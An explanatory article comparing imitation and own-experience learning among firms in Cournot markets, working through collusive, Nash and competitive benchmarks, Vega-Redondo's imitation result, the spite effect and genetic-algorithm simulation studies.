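# Learning by imitation and learning from own experience: how the choice changes outcomes among interacting agents

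## The two ways of learning and the market used to compare them

Agents that meet repeatedly in the same market, such as two airlines on one route or two pricing programs on one website, rarely know exactly how their earnings depend on their own and others' actions. They have to learn this, and can do so in two ways. An agent can compare the results of its own past actions and repeat those that earned more, or it can watch the other agents and copy those that do well. The choice matters because agents that learn from their own results often settle on different prices, quantities or levels of cooperation than agents that copy one another, even in the same game.

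Own-experience learning, which economists call individual learning, means changing one's behaviour by comparing the results of one's own past actions. Imitation, a form of what economists call social learning, means copying other agents, usually those with higher payoffs. In *Modelling Cournot Games as Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Taywade, Harrison and Bagh (2022) distinguish individual learners, which use only their own experience, from social learners, which also use that of others. In *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007) make a sharper distinction based on the comparison behind each decision. An own-experience learner compares its own results at different times, while an imitator compares several agents' results at the same time.

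Either comparison can mislead. A firm's profit changes from one month to the next because of both its own decisions and its rivals'. Firms compared within a single month all faced the same conditions, but comparing their profits doesn't show how much one firm's action raised or lowered every firm's profit, including its own. Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, traced the difference between the two kinds of learning to the spite effect, in which an action lowers one's own payoff but lowers rivals' payoffs more, so it looks successful by comparison.

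### What each learner has to know

Learning from own experience can require very little information. Under the rule win-continue, lose-reverse, a firm keeps changing its quantity in the same direction if its last change raised its profit, and reverses direction if its profit fell. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998), in *Through Trial & Error to Collusion*, note that such a firm needs no information about demand, costs or its rivals' past actions. It only has to remember its own last two quantities and profits, and need not even know that it has rivals. Other own-experience rules require more memory. The simulated firms of Taywade and colleagues keep a running average of the profit from each quantity they have tried, usually choose the quantity with the best average, and occasionally try one at random. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, keeps a running estimate of the long-run value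 of each action in each situation.

Under imitate-the-best, a firm copies the action that earned the highest payoff in the last round, so it must see every rival's action and profit. It needs no knowledge of demand or costs, and no memory beyond the last round. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999), in *Imitation of Successful Behavior in Cournot Markets*, note that imitation takes little skill and is easiest in a symmetric game, where all firms have the same costs and choices. A small firm with old machinery would learn little from the output of a large modern one. A cruder imitator matches the average of the other firms' actions, so it doesn't need to see their profits.

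Some firms calculate their best response, which is the action that earns them the most given what the other firms are doing. To do this, a firm must know how the price depends on total output, what its own costs are and how much its rivals produce. It observes its rivals without copying them and does not need to compare its own past results, so it fits neither definition neatly. Economists often use best response as a benchmark for both ways of learning.

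### The Cournot market

Most of the theory and many of the experiments use a market model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much of the same good to produce, and all firms sell at a single price, which falls as total output rises. A firm that produces more therefore sells more units but lowers the price of every unit, including its rivals'.

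Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) used a version of this market with simple numbers in a laboratory experiment, reported in *From Imitation to Collusion*. The price equals 100 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1 to make. If Q is the total quantity and q is one firm's quantity, that firm's profit is (100 − Q − 1) × q, or (99 − Q) × q. Three outcomes serve as benchmarks, and each is easy to derive for two firms.

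The collusive outcome maximises the firms' joint profit, (99 − Q) × Q, at a total output of Q = 49.5. If the firms split this output evenly, each produces 24.75 units, sells them at a price of 50.5 and earns about 1,225.

The Nash outcome is the one in which no firm can raise its profit by changing only its own action. If the rival produces r, a firm that produces q earns (99 − q − r) × q, which is highest at q = (99 − r)/2, the firm's best response. Both firms are at their best response only when each produces 33. The price is then 34 and each earns 33 × 33 = 1,089. The collusive outcome is not a Nash outcome. If one firm stays at 24.75, the other's best response is to produce 37.125, which raises its own profit to about 1,378 and cuts its rival's to about 919.

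In the competitive outcome, which the literature calls Walrasian after the economist Léon Walras, price equals marginal cost. Here that means a price of 1, a total output of 99 units (49.5 from each firm) and no profit. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) defines the Nash quantity as the one that maximises a firm's profit when the firm allows for its own effect on the price, and the competitive quantity as the one that maximises its profit when it treats the price as fixed.

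| Outcome | Two firms: quantity each | Price | Profit each | Four firms: quantity each | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 24.75 | 50.5 | 1,225 | 12.375 | 50.5 | 613 |
| Nash | 33 | 34 | 1,089 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 392 |
| Competitive | 49.5 | 1 | 0 | 24.75 | 1 | 0 |

With n firms, the total quantity in this market is 49.5 at the collusive outcome, 99n/(n + 1) at the Nash outcome and 99 at the competitive outcome. Only the Nash total depends on the number of firms, and it approaches the competitive total as more firms enter. A firm's quantity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of firms. For example, 24.75 units per firm is the collusive outcome with two firms and the competitive outcome with four.

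The spacing of the benchmarks also depends on the demand curve. With two firms, linear demand and constant unit costs, the benchmark quantities are always in the ratio 3 to 4 to 6. This holds for the market described here and for the two-firm market of Bosch-Domènech and Vriend, where the quantities are 15, 20 and 30. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2012) used a curved demand function in its experiment, which put the quantities at 0.1, 3 and 6. This separates the outcomes more clearly and makes cheating on a collusive partner more tempting.

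Firms that repeatedly best-respond to the last round tend towards the Nash outcome. Two firms that start at 24.75 each would both move to 37.125, then to about 30.9, then to about 34.0, in ever smaller swings around the Nash value of 33. With three or more firms adjusting at once, the swings may not die out. Ding and colleagues let each firm adjust only with some probability in each round, and the process then settles at Nash.

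More elaborate calculation can lead to a different outcome. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study firms that hold beliefs about their rivals' strategies, respond to those beliefs almost optimally, and drop beliefs that their observations contradict. The firms sometimes drop sound beliefs too, especially when they expect low profits. A firm with low profits is therefore the most likely to disrupt an arrangement, so the arrangements that last are those in which even the lowest-earning firm does well. Wang and Wu prove that if the firms are patient, remember enough and observe one another accurately enough, the learning rule can be set so that even the lowest-earning firm makes more than its Nash profit in the long run.

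### Better for whom

The firms rank the three outcomes in the order of the table, with collusion at the top, and buyers rank them in the reverse order. A standard measure of buyers' gain is the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay, which in this market equals half the square of the total quantity. With two firms, it is about 1,225 under collusion, 2,178 at the Nash outcome and 4,901 at the competitive outcome. Adding the firms' profits gives totals of about 3,675, 4,356 and 4,901, so collusion is the worst of the three outcomes for firms and buyers together.

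Much of the literature judges outcomes only by how well the firms do. Friedman and colleagues state that consumers are not players in the game, so "social efficiency" in their paper means the outcome a cartel would choose. A finding that players "learn to cooperate" would mean higher prices in an actual market, though a reader who misses this definition could take it for good news.

In other games, cooperation between the agents harms nobody. In one public goods game, for example, four players hold 10 tokens each and may put any number into a common pot, which the organiser doubles and shares out equally. Each player ends with 20 tokens if everyone gives everything, and with 10 if nobody gives. Yet a token in the pot returns only half a token to the player who gave it, so each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do. The temptation is the same as in the Cournot market,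 and Ding and colleagues note that economists may treat that market as a metaphor for social dilemmas in general. Unlike the market, however, the public goods game has no outside buyers who pay more when the players cooperate. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, similarly note that cooperation between learning programs is bad in a pricing game but may be desirable in other settings.

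### The two comparisons in one market

In the two-firm market, the two kinds of learning can lead a firm to opposite conclusions from the same events. For example, firm A produces 30 units and firm B produces 40. The price is 30, A earns 870 and B earns 1,160. In the next round, A raises its quantity to 35 while B stays at 40. The price drops to 25, A earns 840 and B earns 960.

If A learns from its own experience, it compares its profit of 840 with the 870 it earned before, concludes that the increase was a mistake and goes back towards 30. This brings it closer to 29.5, its best response to B's quantity of 40. If A imitates, it compares its 840 with B's 960 and raises its quantity again, to 40. The price then falls to 20 and both firms earn 760.

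However, own-experience learning does not always lead to the best response. Suppose both firms follow win-continue, lose-reverse, and both cut their quantity from 33 to 32 in the same round. The price rises to 36 and each earns 1,120 instead of 1,089, so both keep cutting until they pass the collusive quantity, where a further cut lowers their profits and they reverse. Huck and colleagues proved that two firms with the same costs end up close to the joint profit maximum in this way, and their simulations gave the same result with up to ten firms. If the firms start at different quantities and both cut back, the smaller firm usually sees its profit fall first and begins raising its quantity while the larger one is still cutting, so the gap between their quantities closes.

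Friedman and colleagues report that the same rule leads to the collusive outcome when firms move simultaneously and to the Nash outcome when they take turns. If one firm cuts from 33 to 32 while the other stays put, it earns 1,088, one less than before, and goes back to 33.

The outcome also depends on how a firm scores its options. Some models let a firm judge quantities it has not tried by their hypothetical profit, which is what they would have earned had the market price stayed the same. This is learning from own experience only in a loose sense, though the firm still doesn't look at its rivals' results. At the Nash price of 34, such a firm would expect to earn 1,320 from producing 40 units. In fact, the extra output would lower the price to 27 and the firm's profit from 1,089 to 1,040. Vallee and Yildizoglu show that firms that score their options this way drift to the competitive outcome,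 because more output looks profitable as long as the price is above marginal cost.

Learning from own experience has thus led to all three benchmark outcomes: collusive in the work of Huck and colleagues, Nash in Vriend's simulations, and competitive in those of Vallee and Yildizoglu. Predicting where such learners will end up requires knowing how they score their actions and when they move.

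## Copying the most profitable rival: Vega-Redondo's result

The basic theory of imitation, by contrast, predicts a single outcome. Vega-Redondo (1997) proved in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that firms end up at the competitive outcome if they copy their most profitable rival and occasionally try a random quantity. This holds even with only two firms, although both would earn more if they produced less.

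### The model

A fixed number of firms with identical costs sell the same good in a Cournot market. Each firm picks its quantity from a finite list, such as 0, 0.5, 1 and so on. After every round, the firms follow imitate-the-best, but not every firm gets to change its quantity each time.

Each firm also has a small chance of ignoring the rule and picking any quantity from the list at random. Economists call this a mistake or, borrowing from biology, a mutation. *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* (Schipper, 2005) suggests three interpretations: the firm is experimenting, it has made an error, or an inexperienced newcomer has replaced it.

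Without mistakes, the model would predict very little, because once all firms produce the same quantity, they earn the same profit and have no better performer to copy. Two firms that started at the collusive quantity would stay there, and so would two that started at the Nash quantity. Mistakes narrow the prediction because some of these resting points are much easier to leave than others.

### What happens after one mistake

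The table shows why, using the two-firm market in which the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 1. In each row, both firms start at the same quantity, and then one of them changes its quantity.

| Both start at | One moves to | New price | Mover's profit, before and after | Rival's profit after | Mover compares with its own past | Firms compare with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
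| 24.75 (collusive) | 30 | 45.25 | 1,225 → 1,328 | 1,095 | Keeps the change | Rival copies it |
| 33 (Nash) | 40 | 27 | 1,089 → 1,040 | 858 | Goes back | Rival copies it |
| 49.5 (competitive) | 40 | 10.5 | 0 → 380 | 470 | Keeps the change | Mover goes back |
| 49.5 (competitive) | 50 | 0.5 | 0 → −25 | −24.75 | Goes back | Mover goes back |

Between the collusive and Nash quantities, the two comparisons can agree, but at the Nash quantity they disagree. A firm that raises its output from 33 to 40 loses 49 in profit, so judged against its own past profit, the move was a mistake. Its rival loses 231 and now earns 182 less than the firm that moved, so it copies the move. Both firms end up producing 40 and earning 760 each.

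At the competitive quantity, by contrast, a firm can raise its own profit and still earn less than its rival. If it cuts output from 49.5 to 40, its profit rises from zero to 380, which is a success by its own record. But the cut also raises the price for the rival, which still sells 49.5 units and earns 470. The firm therefore copies its rival and returns to 49.5.

All firms sell at the same price, so with a constant unit cost the difference between two firms' profits is simply

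(price − unit cost) × (difference in quantity).

In the second row this is 26 × 7 = 182, and in the third it is 9.5 × 9.5, or about 90. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) note in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that the largest producer earns the most whenever the price exceeds marginal cost, and the smallest producer does best whenever the price is below it. Copying therefore pushes output up when the price is above marginal cost and down when it is below.

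Output need not rise steadily. If both firms produce 33 and one raises its output to 60, the price falls to 7, but that firm still earns 360 while its rival earns 198. The rival copies it, the price drops to zero and each firm loses 60. If one firm then cuts its output to 49.5, it loses less than the other, which copies the cut.

### Stochastic stability

To work out which resting point will prevail, economists look at the share of time the firms spend at each one over a very long run. A resting point is stochastically stable if its share does not shrink to zero as the chance of a mistake approaches zero.

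The result follows largely from counting the mistakes needed to reach or leave the competitive outcome. If both firms produce the same quantity other than 49.5 and one switches to 49.5 by mistake, it earns more than its rival, which then copies it. A single mistake is therefore enough to reach the competitive outcome, but leaving it always takes more than one. In the two-firm market, both firms have to err at about the same time, for instance by both dropping to 40, where neither has a better performer to copy.

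If each firm errs once in a hundred rounds, one or the other errs about every 50 rounds, but both err in the same round only about once in 10,000. If each errs once in a thousand rounds, the intervals are about 500 rounds and a million. As mistakes become rarer, the firms spend more of their time at the competitive outcome, which is the only stochastically stable one. In *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2001), Schipper adds that convergence is fast compared with many similar models, because it takes just one suitable mistake.

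### Why the price effect cancels

Imitate-the-best favours the firm that is ahead of its rivals, whatever it earns in absolute terms. It leads to the same place as a deliberate attempt to get ahead. Suppose a firm maximises its own profit minus the average profit of its rivals. Let q be its quantity, r its rivals' average quantity, P(Q) the price at total output Q, and C(q) the cost of producing q. Its lead is then

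P(Q) × (q − r) − C(q) + the rivals' average cost.

If the firm produces slightly more, its lead changes at the rate

P′(Q) × (q − r) + P(Q) − C′(q),

where P′(Q) is the change in price per extra unit (a negative number) and C′(q) is marginal cost. The lead is greatest where this rate is zero. When all firms choose the same quantity, q equals r and the first term disappears, which leaves P(Q) = C′(q): price equals marginal cost.

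A firm that maximises only its own profit has P′(Q) × q in place of the first term. It limits its output because producing more lowers the price of everything it sells. A firm that wants to earn more than its average rival has no such reason, because the lower price costs that rival just as much.

In the two-firm example, the lead is (99 − q − r) × (q − r), which equals (99q − q²) − (99r − r²). The firm controls only the first bracket, which is largest at the competitive quantity, q = 49.5. A firm that cares only about beating its rival would therefore produce that quantity whatever the rival did.

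Vallee and Yildizoglu derive the same cancellation for a small change by one firm. At the competitive outcome, price equals marginal cost, so those terms also cancel, and the firm's lead changes by P′(Q) times the square of the change in its quantity. This is negative for both increases and cuts, so the firm falls behind either way.

### Schaffer's stability test and Hamilton's spite

The idea of an outcome that resists mutants comes from biology. John Maynard Smith defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that a small number of mutants cannot invade once the whole population uses it. His definition assumes an infinite population, in which mutants and ordinary members face the same mix of opponents. Under that assumption, every evolutionarily stable strategy is also a Nash strategy.

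Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended evolutionary stability to finite populations. In a market with a few firms, a mutant competes only with ordinary firms, while each ordinary firm has the mutant among its competitors. A quantity passes Schaffer's test if an ordinary firm producing it earns at least as much as the mutant, whatever the mutant does. The competitive quantity passes, but the Nash quantity of 33 units fails because a mutant that produces 40 earns 1,040 while the firm that stays at 33 earns 858. *The evolution of Walrasian behavior in oligopolies* (2000) contains a general proof that, in Cournot markets, the single outcomes that are stable in this sense are exactly the symmetric competitive ones.

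Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may treat firms as profit maximisers because the market drives out firms that behave otherwise. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989), Schaffer showed that this is not generally true when firms have market power. A firm that gives up some profit reduces its own chance of survival, but it is still more likely to survive than its profit-maximising competitors if it harms them more.

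Schaffer described this as an application of the biologist W. D. Hamilton's theory of spite. An animal acts spitefully if it harms both itself and another. Natural selection can favour such behaviour if it lowers the animal's own fitness by less than it lowers the average fitness of the rest of the population. The move from 33 to 40 meets this condition because it costs the mover 49 and its rival 231. This is the spite effect, though neither firm need intend harm. One firm may have chosen 40 by accident, and its rival copies it because it appears profitable.

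Hamilton's condition also requires a population that is not very large. The number of firms matters in the Cournot market too. With 99 firms in the example market, the Nash quantity is 0.99 units per firm and the competitive quantity is 1, so it hardly matters which prevails.

### Firms that remember the last round

Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, objects that Vega-Redondo's firms immediately forget last round's profits. A biological population has no memory of what its members' ancestors earned, but a firm usually knows whether its profit has just fallen. Alós-Ferrer also questions whether firms without this memory can be said to learn by trial and error, since a firm can recognise an error only by comparing its current result with earlier ones.

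He therefore lets firms remember one or more past rounds and copy the quantity that earned the most in any of them, whichever firm produced it. The firms still only imitate, but remembering even one round makes every common quantity from the Nash level to the competitive level stochastically stable, for any number of firms.

Suppose both firms in the example market produce 40 and earn 760. If one raises its output to 45, it earns 630 and its rival earns 560. The firm that moved now earns more than its rival, but both remember earning 760 at 40, so both produce 40 again. If one firm instead cuts its output to 35, its profit rises from 760 to 840, but its rival earns 960 at 40, so the firm that moved copies its rival and returns to 40.

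The firms leave an output of 40 each only after two mistakes, which can move them to a lower or higher output. If both drop to 39, each earns 819 and neither has a reason to return. If one goes to 41 while the other goes to 39, the price stays at 20, the larger firm earns 779, and both settle on 41.

Alós-Ferrer shows that, with three or more firms, two mistakes cannot take the market directly to a lower quantity within the range. The market can still get there indirectly. For three firms in the example market, the competitive quantity is 33 each. Suppose one firm stops producing just as another raises its quantity to 50. The price rises to 17, the firm producing 50 earns 800 and the third firm earns 528, so all three move to 50. The price then falls to zero and each loses 50. Once the firms no longer remember the round in which producing 50 earned 800, a single firm that cuts to 25 loses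 only half as much as the others, and they copy it. Each firm then produces almost exactly the Nash quantity of 24.75.

Alós-Ferrer suggests, while calling the interpretation risky, that such a market might move in near-cycles. Output would rise slowly until a firm produced more than the competitive quantity. That firm would succeed briefly, but its move would trigger a fall to much lower quantities.

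The result depends on firms being able to act on what they remember. Alós-Ferrer drops Vega-Redondo's assumption that some firms stay put in a given round, because those firms might forget the better profits before they could react. The outcome is also competitive under other ways of combining the two kinds of learning. In *From walrasian oligopolies to natural monopolyan* (1997), Alós Ferrer, Ania Martínez and Vega-Redondo study firms that imitate, learn from their own experience and experiment locally. They still find that price settles at marginal cost for any fixed set of two or more firms.

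### Firms with unequal costs

Vega-Redondo's firms are identical, so one earns more than another only if they produce different quantities. Apesteguia and colleagues studied the case where one firm has slightly lower fixed costs and its rivals do not take this into account. They proved that every state in which all firms produce the same quantity from the list then becomes stochastically stable, provided that the quantities on the list are close enough together.

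Suppose firm A in the two-firm example has a cost advantage of 50 per round, and both firms produce 49.5. If A cuts its quantity to 45, it earns 202.5 from sales plus its advantage of 50, or 252.5 in total, while B earns about 223. B concludes that 45 is the better quantity and copies it, though A is ahead only because of its lower costs. Each further cut also reduces A's earnings from sales relative to B's, but if the cut is small enough, the difference is less than 50, so A stays ahead and B copies it again. With steps of half a unit, A can lead B from 49.5 down to zero, and by the same logic it can lead B up again.

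A set of 10,000 simulations, each lasting 60 rounds, tested whether this matters when mistakes are fairly common. Average profits, not counting the cost advantage itself, were 35% higher than with equal costs when firms chose at random 20% of the time, and 38% higher when they did so 10% of the time.

They then ran the same comparison with 45 students at University College London. The students played in fixed groups of three for 60 rounds, choosing quantities from 20 (collusive) through 30 (Nash) to 40 (competitive). They did not know how their earnings were calculated, but after each round they saw everyone's choices and earnings. In eight of the 15 groups, one player received an undisclosed bonus of 50 points per round.

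The bonus made no significant difference. The average quantity was 34.7 with it and 34.1 without it, and profits were about 40% below the Nash level in both cases. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues conclude that the competitive outcome remains a good predictor of behaviour. The most common choice was indeed the competitive quantity of 40, but the averages are closer to the Nash quantity. Because 40 was also the highest quantity allowed, any variation in choices had to bring the average below 40. The experiment gives stronger support to the claim that unequal costs do not prevent low profits than to the exact competitive prediction. The published version (2010) added a theory in which players mix imitation with other kinds of learning.

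### Beyond the Cournot market

Schipper extended Vega-Redondo's result to a wider class of games, in which each player's payoff depends on its own action and on an aggregate of everyone's actions, such as total output. The games must also be quasi-submodular, meaning that if a higher action pays better than a lower one at some level of the aggregate, it also pays better when the aggregate is lower. Imitators then end up where each player does the best it can while treating the aggregate as fixed, as a competitive firm treats the price.

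One of his examples is a common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground. Each user divides its effort between the resource and an outside activity with a fixed return, and the average return from the resource falls as total use rises. If users copy whoever earns the most, they expand their use until the resource yields no more than the outside activity. The arithmetic is the same as in the Cournot market, but no buyers gain from the lower returns, so everyone ends up worse off.

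Another example is a contest in which two players bid for a prize worth 100 and pay their bids whether they win or lose. Each player's chance of winning is proportional to the square root of its bid. At the Nash outcome, each bids 12.5 and expects to gain 37.5. If one raises its bid to 25, its expected gain falls to about 34, but the other's falls to about 29. Players who copy the bid with the higher expected payoff end up bidding 25 each and expect to gain only 25.

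Schipper's examples also include sellers who set prices for complementary products, which buyers use together, but not sellers who set prices for substitutes. The result therefore does not automatically carry over to ordinary price competition between rival shops.

### Imitators facing best responders

Two imitators drive each other's profits to zero, but an imitator can do very well against a firm that calculates its best response. Suppose A imitates, B best-responds, and they start at 25 and 37 units. B earns more, so A copies its 37 units. B's best response is then 31, which brings the price to 32. A now earns 1,147 and B earns 961. A has no better performer to copy and B has no better response, so neither changes its output. A earns more than its Nash profit of 1,089 without knowing anything about demand.

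Schipper analysed markets with any mix of imitators and best responders. Without mistakes, the firms settle where each imitator earns at least as much as each best responder. With occasional mistakes, and under conditions that rising marginal costs help to satisfy, imitators earn strictly more in the long run. The published version of the paper (Schipper 2009) reaches the same conclusion. The outcome resembles Heinrich von Stackelberg's model, in which an independent firm sets its output and a dependent firm adapts to it. The imitator does not cut back when its output is large, so the best responder has to produce less.

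A best responder could copy the imitator too, but it would earn less. If A produces 49.5, B's best response is 24.75, which earns B about 613 while A earns 1,225. B could close the gap by matching A's quantity, but both profits would then fall to zero. Schipper compares this to the German proverb that the wiser one gives in.

He had set out to prove Friedman's conjecture but concluded that it was false in this market. If firms with higher profits grow or survive at the expense of others, imitators would displace firms that try to maximise profit. But he expects the result to fail if imitators remember more than one round, since they might notice that raising output had lowered their own profits.

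### Firms that choose how to learn

Schipper's best responders never change their rule. Ding and colleagues let firms switch between imitation and best response based on how well each rule has performed, and find that best responders can then survive. A firm reconsidering its rule compares the average profit each firm has earned since adopting its current rule. It may then adopt the rule of the most successful firm, but it can adopt an unused rule only by mistake. Eventually, all firms use the same rule.

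Suppose two imitators have spent ten rounds at the competitive outcome, earning nothing, and one switches to best response by mistake. That firm cuts its quantity from 49.5 to 24.75 and earns 613. The remaining imitator earns 1,225 in that round, but its average over all 11 rounds is only 111. Best response has been used for only one round, so its average is 613. The imitator may therefore switch as well, and the two firms then settle at the Nash outcome.

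This example relies on comparing averages over different lengths of time, but Ding and colleagues describe a second route that does not. A firm may switch to best response without changing its quantity at first. Both rules then have the same average profit, and the other firms may also switch by chance before any firm changes its quantity.

Returning to the competitive outcome also takes one mistake in the choice of rule. If a best responder at the Nash outcome becomes an imitator, it keeps producing 33 and earning the same profit, so nothing stops the other firm from becoming an imitator too. A single mistake in quantity can then move the two imitators to the competitive outcome.

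If firms make mistakes about rules less often than about quantities, exactly two situations are stable in the long run: all firms best-respond and produce the Nash quantity, or all firms imitate and produce the competitive quantity. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, imitators may also settle on a range of other quantities, from 33 to 66 in the two-firm example.

With three or more firms and closely enough spaced quantities to choose from, the range starts at zero. Ding and colleagues give an example with four firms in which the collusive, Nash and competitive quantities are 10, 15 and 18, and imitators can settle on any whole number from 0 to 60. The collusive outcome is one of many possibilities, and nothing in the model singles it out.

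## Simulated firms: Vriend's comparison and the dispute over it

Proofs like Vega-Redondo's require firms that follow simple rules. To study firms that consider many possible quantities, economists have used genetic algorithms, computer search methods based on natural selection. Vriend used one to compare imitation with own-experience learning in a Cournot market. His imitators reached the competitive outcome and his own-experience learners reached the Nash outcome, but in other economists' simulations own-experience learners reached the competitive outcome too. Much of the disagreement resulted from differences in how the simulated firms judged quantities they had not tried.

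### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm keeps a list of candidate solutions, which here are quantities a firm could produce. It scores each candidate, usually based on profit, and then makes a new list through selection, crossover and mutation.

Selection draws candidates from the old list at random, but gives those with higher scores a better chance. In the most common version, the chance is proportional to the score, so a quantity that earned 1,500 is 25% more likely to be drawn than one that earned 1,200. The new list can therefore contain several copies of a successful quantity and none of an unsuccessful one.

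Crossover combines parts of two candidates. Many programs write each quantity as a binary number, so 40 becomes 0101000 and 50 becomes 0110010. If the program cuts both numbers after the third digit and swaps the last four digits, it gets 0100010 and 0111000, which are 34 and 56.

Mutation occasionally changes a candidate at random, for instance by flipping a digit. Flipping the last digit of 0101000 turns 40 into 41, but flipping the first turns it into 104.

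Alkemade, La Poutré and Amman (2004), in *The separation of economic versus EA parameters in EA-learning*, interpret crossover as an exchange of information and mutation as an error or an innovation. They also mention a common objection to letting all firms draw on one list, that real firms often go to great lengths to hide their strategies. They conclude that a shared list is realistic only if the strategies are simple actions that rivals can observe, such as how much a firm produces.

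### Vriend's comparison

Vriend used the genetic algorithm in two ways. In the imitation version, the market has a single list with one quantity for each firm. Each firm produces its quantity, and the algorithm then makes a new list that favours the quantities of the most profitable firms. A firm can therefore end up with a rival's quantity, or with a mixture of two firms' quantities.

In the own-experience version, each firm has its own list of quantities and its own algorithm. The firm tries quantities from its list, and the algorithm revises the list using only that firm's results. Vriend let the firms trade for 100 rounds between revisions.

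In *On Two Types of GA-Learning*, Vriend (2002) describes this version as a genetic algorithm combined with a classifier system, which is a program that chooses among rules according to how well they have worked. He adds that researchers often neglected the difference between the two versions, although it can greatly change results in a general class of problems.

A market that Alkemade and colleagues used shows why the two versions diverge. Four firms each have a unit cost of 56, and the price is 256 minus total output. Each firm produces 25 units at the collusive outcome, 40 at the Nash outcome and 50 at the competitive outcome. Suppose all four produce 40 and earn 1,600 each, and then one raises its output to 50. The price falls from 96 to 86, so that firm earns 1,500 and the others earn 1,200 each.

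If the firms share a list, 50 is now the best-scoring quantity on it. It makes up a quarter of the list but has a 29% chance of being selected at each draw, so it tends to spread. If the firm has its own list, the algorithm favours 40, because the firm earned 1,600 from 40 units and 1,500 from 50.

Vallee and Yildizoglu show that, in general, when firms share a list and profits are positive, raising output improves a firm's chance of selection if its own profit rises by a larger percentage than its rivals' combined profit, or falls by a smaller one. Here the firm's profit falls by about 6% and its rivals' combined profit by 25%. This spite effect pushes output towards the competitive level as long as firms still make some profit near that level.

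### Own-experience learners that reached the competitive outcome

Vriend's findings conflicted with earlier work. Arifovic (1994), in *Genetic Algorithm Learning and the Cobweb Model*, had applied genetic algorithms to a market in which firms decide how much to produce before they know the price. The firms are price-takers, meaning that each assumes it cannot influence the price. Other models of learning had not fully explained how people behave in laboratory versions of this market, and Arifovic wanted to know whether the algorithm could reproduce that behaviour. Her simulated firms reached the competitive outcome both when they learned from one another and when they learned only from their own experience.

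Arifovic and Maschek (2006), in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, then ran new simulations, varying both the algorithm and the market. They confirmed that imitators reach the competitive outcome, but attributed Vriend's Nash outcome to the way his program scored quantities, combined with his cost function. If they were right, the difference Vriend had called essential could result from how he set up his simulation.

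Vallee and Yildizoglu set out to resolve the dispute. In the published version of their paper, *Convergence in the finite Cournot oligopoly with social and individual learning* (2009), they point out that all three earlier studies relied on simulations, which made it hard to see why the studies agreed about imitation but not about learning from own experience.

### Hypothetical and earned profit

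Their explanation is that the own-experience learners in these studies scored quantities differently. In Arifovic and Maschek's simulations, a firm scores every quantity on its list after each round by the profit it would have earned at the last market price, even if it has never produced that much. Vriend's firms score a quantity by the profit they earned when they produced it.

In the four-firm market, the method of scoring determines whether 40 or 50 units looks better when the rivals produce 40 each.

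| How the firm scores a quantity | Score of 40 | Score of 50 | Quantity favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation: profits of different firms in the same round | 1,200 | 1,500 | 50 |
| Own experience: profits earned in different rounds | 1,600 | 1,500 | 40 |
| Own experience: hypothetical profit at the last price of 96 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 50 |

The hypothetical score of 2,000 is too high because it leaves out the fall in price that the extra ten units would cause. A firm that scores quantities this way behaves as a price-taker even if it is one of only four sellers, so its list can settle only at the competitive outcome.

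A firm that scores each quantity by the profit it earned doesn't need to know that its output affects the price. The firm gets a lower price, on average, in rounds when it produces more, and this lowers the scores of its larger quantities. If it has tried each quantity often enough, the one with the highest score is its best response. When every firm produces its best response, the market is at the Nash outcome.

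Hypothetical profit and imitation lead to the same outcome because both compare quantities at a single price. An imitator compares firms that sold at the same price, and a firm using hypothetical profit compares all the quantities on its list at the last price. In both cases, the larger quantity appears more profitable whenever the price is above marginal cost. This fits the phrase "virtual spite-effect" in the subtitle of Arifovic and Maschek's paper, since a firm using hypothetical profit copies nobody but favours the same quantities as it would if it compared itself with rivals. Reinforcement learning raises the same question of how to score untried actions.

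### Vallee and Yildizoglu's simulation

Vallee and Yildizoglu tested this explanation in a market with 20 firms. The price is again 256 minus total output, but it costs a firm 56q + q² to produce q units. At the Nash outcome, each firm produces 8.70 units and the price is 82.1. At the competitive outcome, each produces 9.09 units and the price is 74.2. Because marginal cost rises with output, firms still make a profit at the competitive outcome, but only about 83 each, compared with 151 at the Nash outcome.

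Each firm had its own list of 20 quantities. The algorithm used selection and mutation but not crossover, and it revised every list 300 times in a run. The economists ran each version of the simulation 25 times.

When firms used hypothetical profit and always produced the best-scoring quantity, the price quickly reached the competitive level in every run. When firms used earned profit, the result depended on how many rounds they traded between revisions and how they chose which quantity to produce. Vallee and Yildizoglu tried intervals of 1, 10, 50 and 100 rounds, though the working paper's appendix gives the second interval as 20. Firms either picked a quantity from their list completely at random, picked at random with better odds for higher scores, or always produced the best-scoring one.

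With one round between revisions, the firms had trouble reaching the Nash price no matter how they chose, and those that chose completely at random did worst. With the second interval, the firms that took scores into account already did fairly well. With 50 or 100 rounds, both groups that chose with some randomness reached the Nash price, the completely random group sooner. Firms that always produced the best-scoring quantity had more difficulty settling. They tended to overestimate their effect on the price and cut output too far.

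With one round, the algorithm fails partly because the firm makes too few trials. The algorithm revises a list of 20 quantities after the firm has tried just one of them, and the initial scores of the others are random numbers. With 100 rounds and completely random choice, a firm tries each quantity about five times on average before the next revision.

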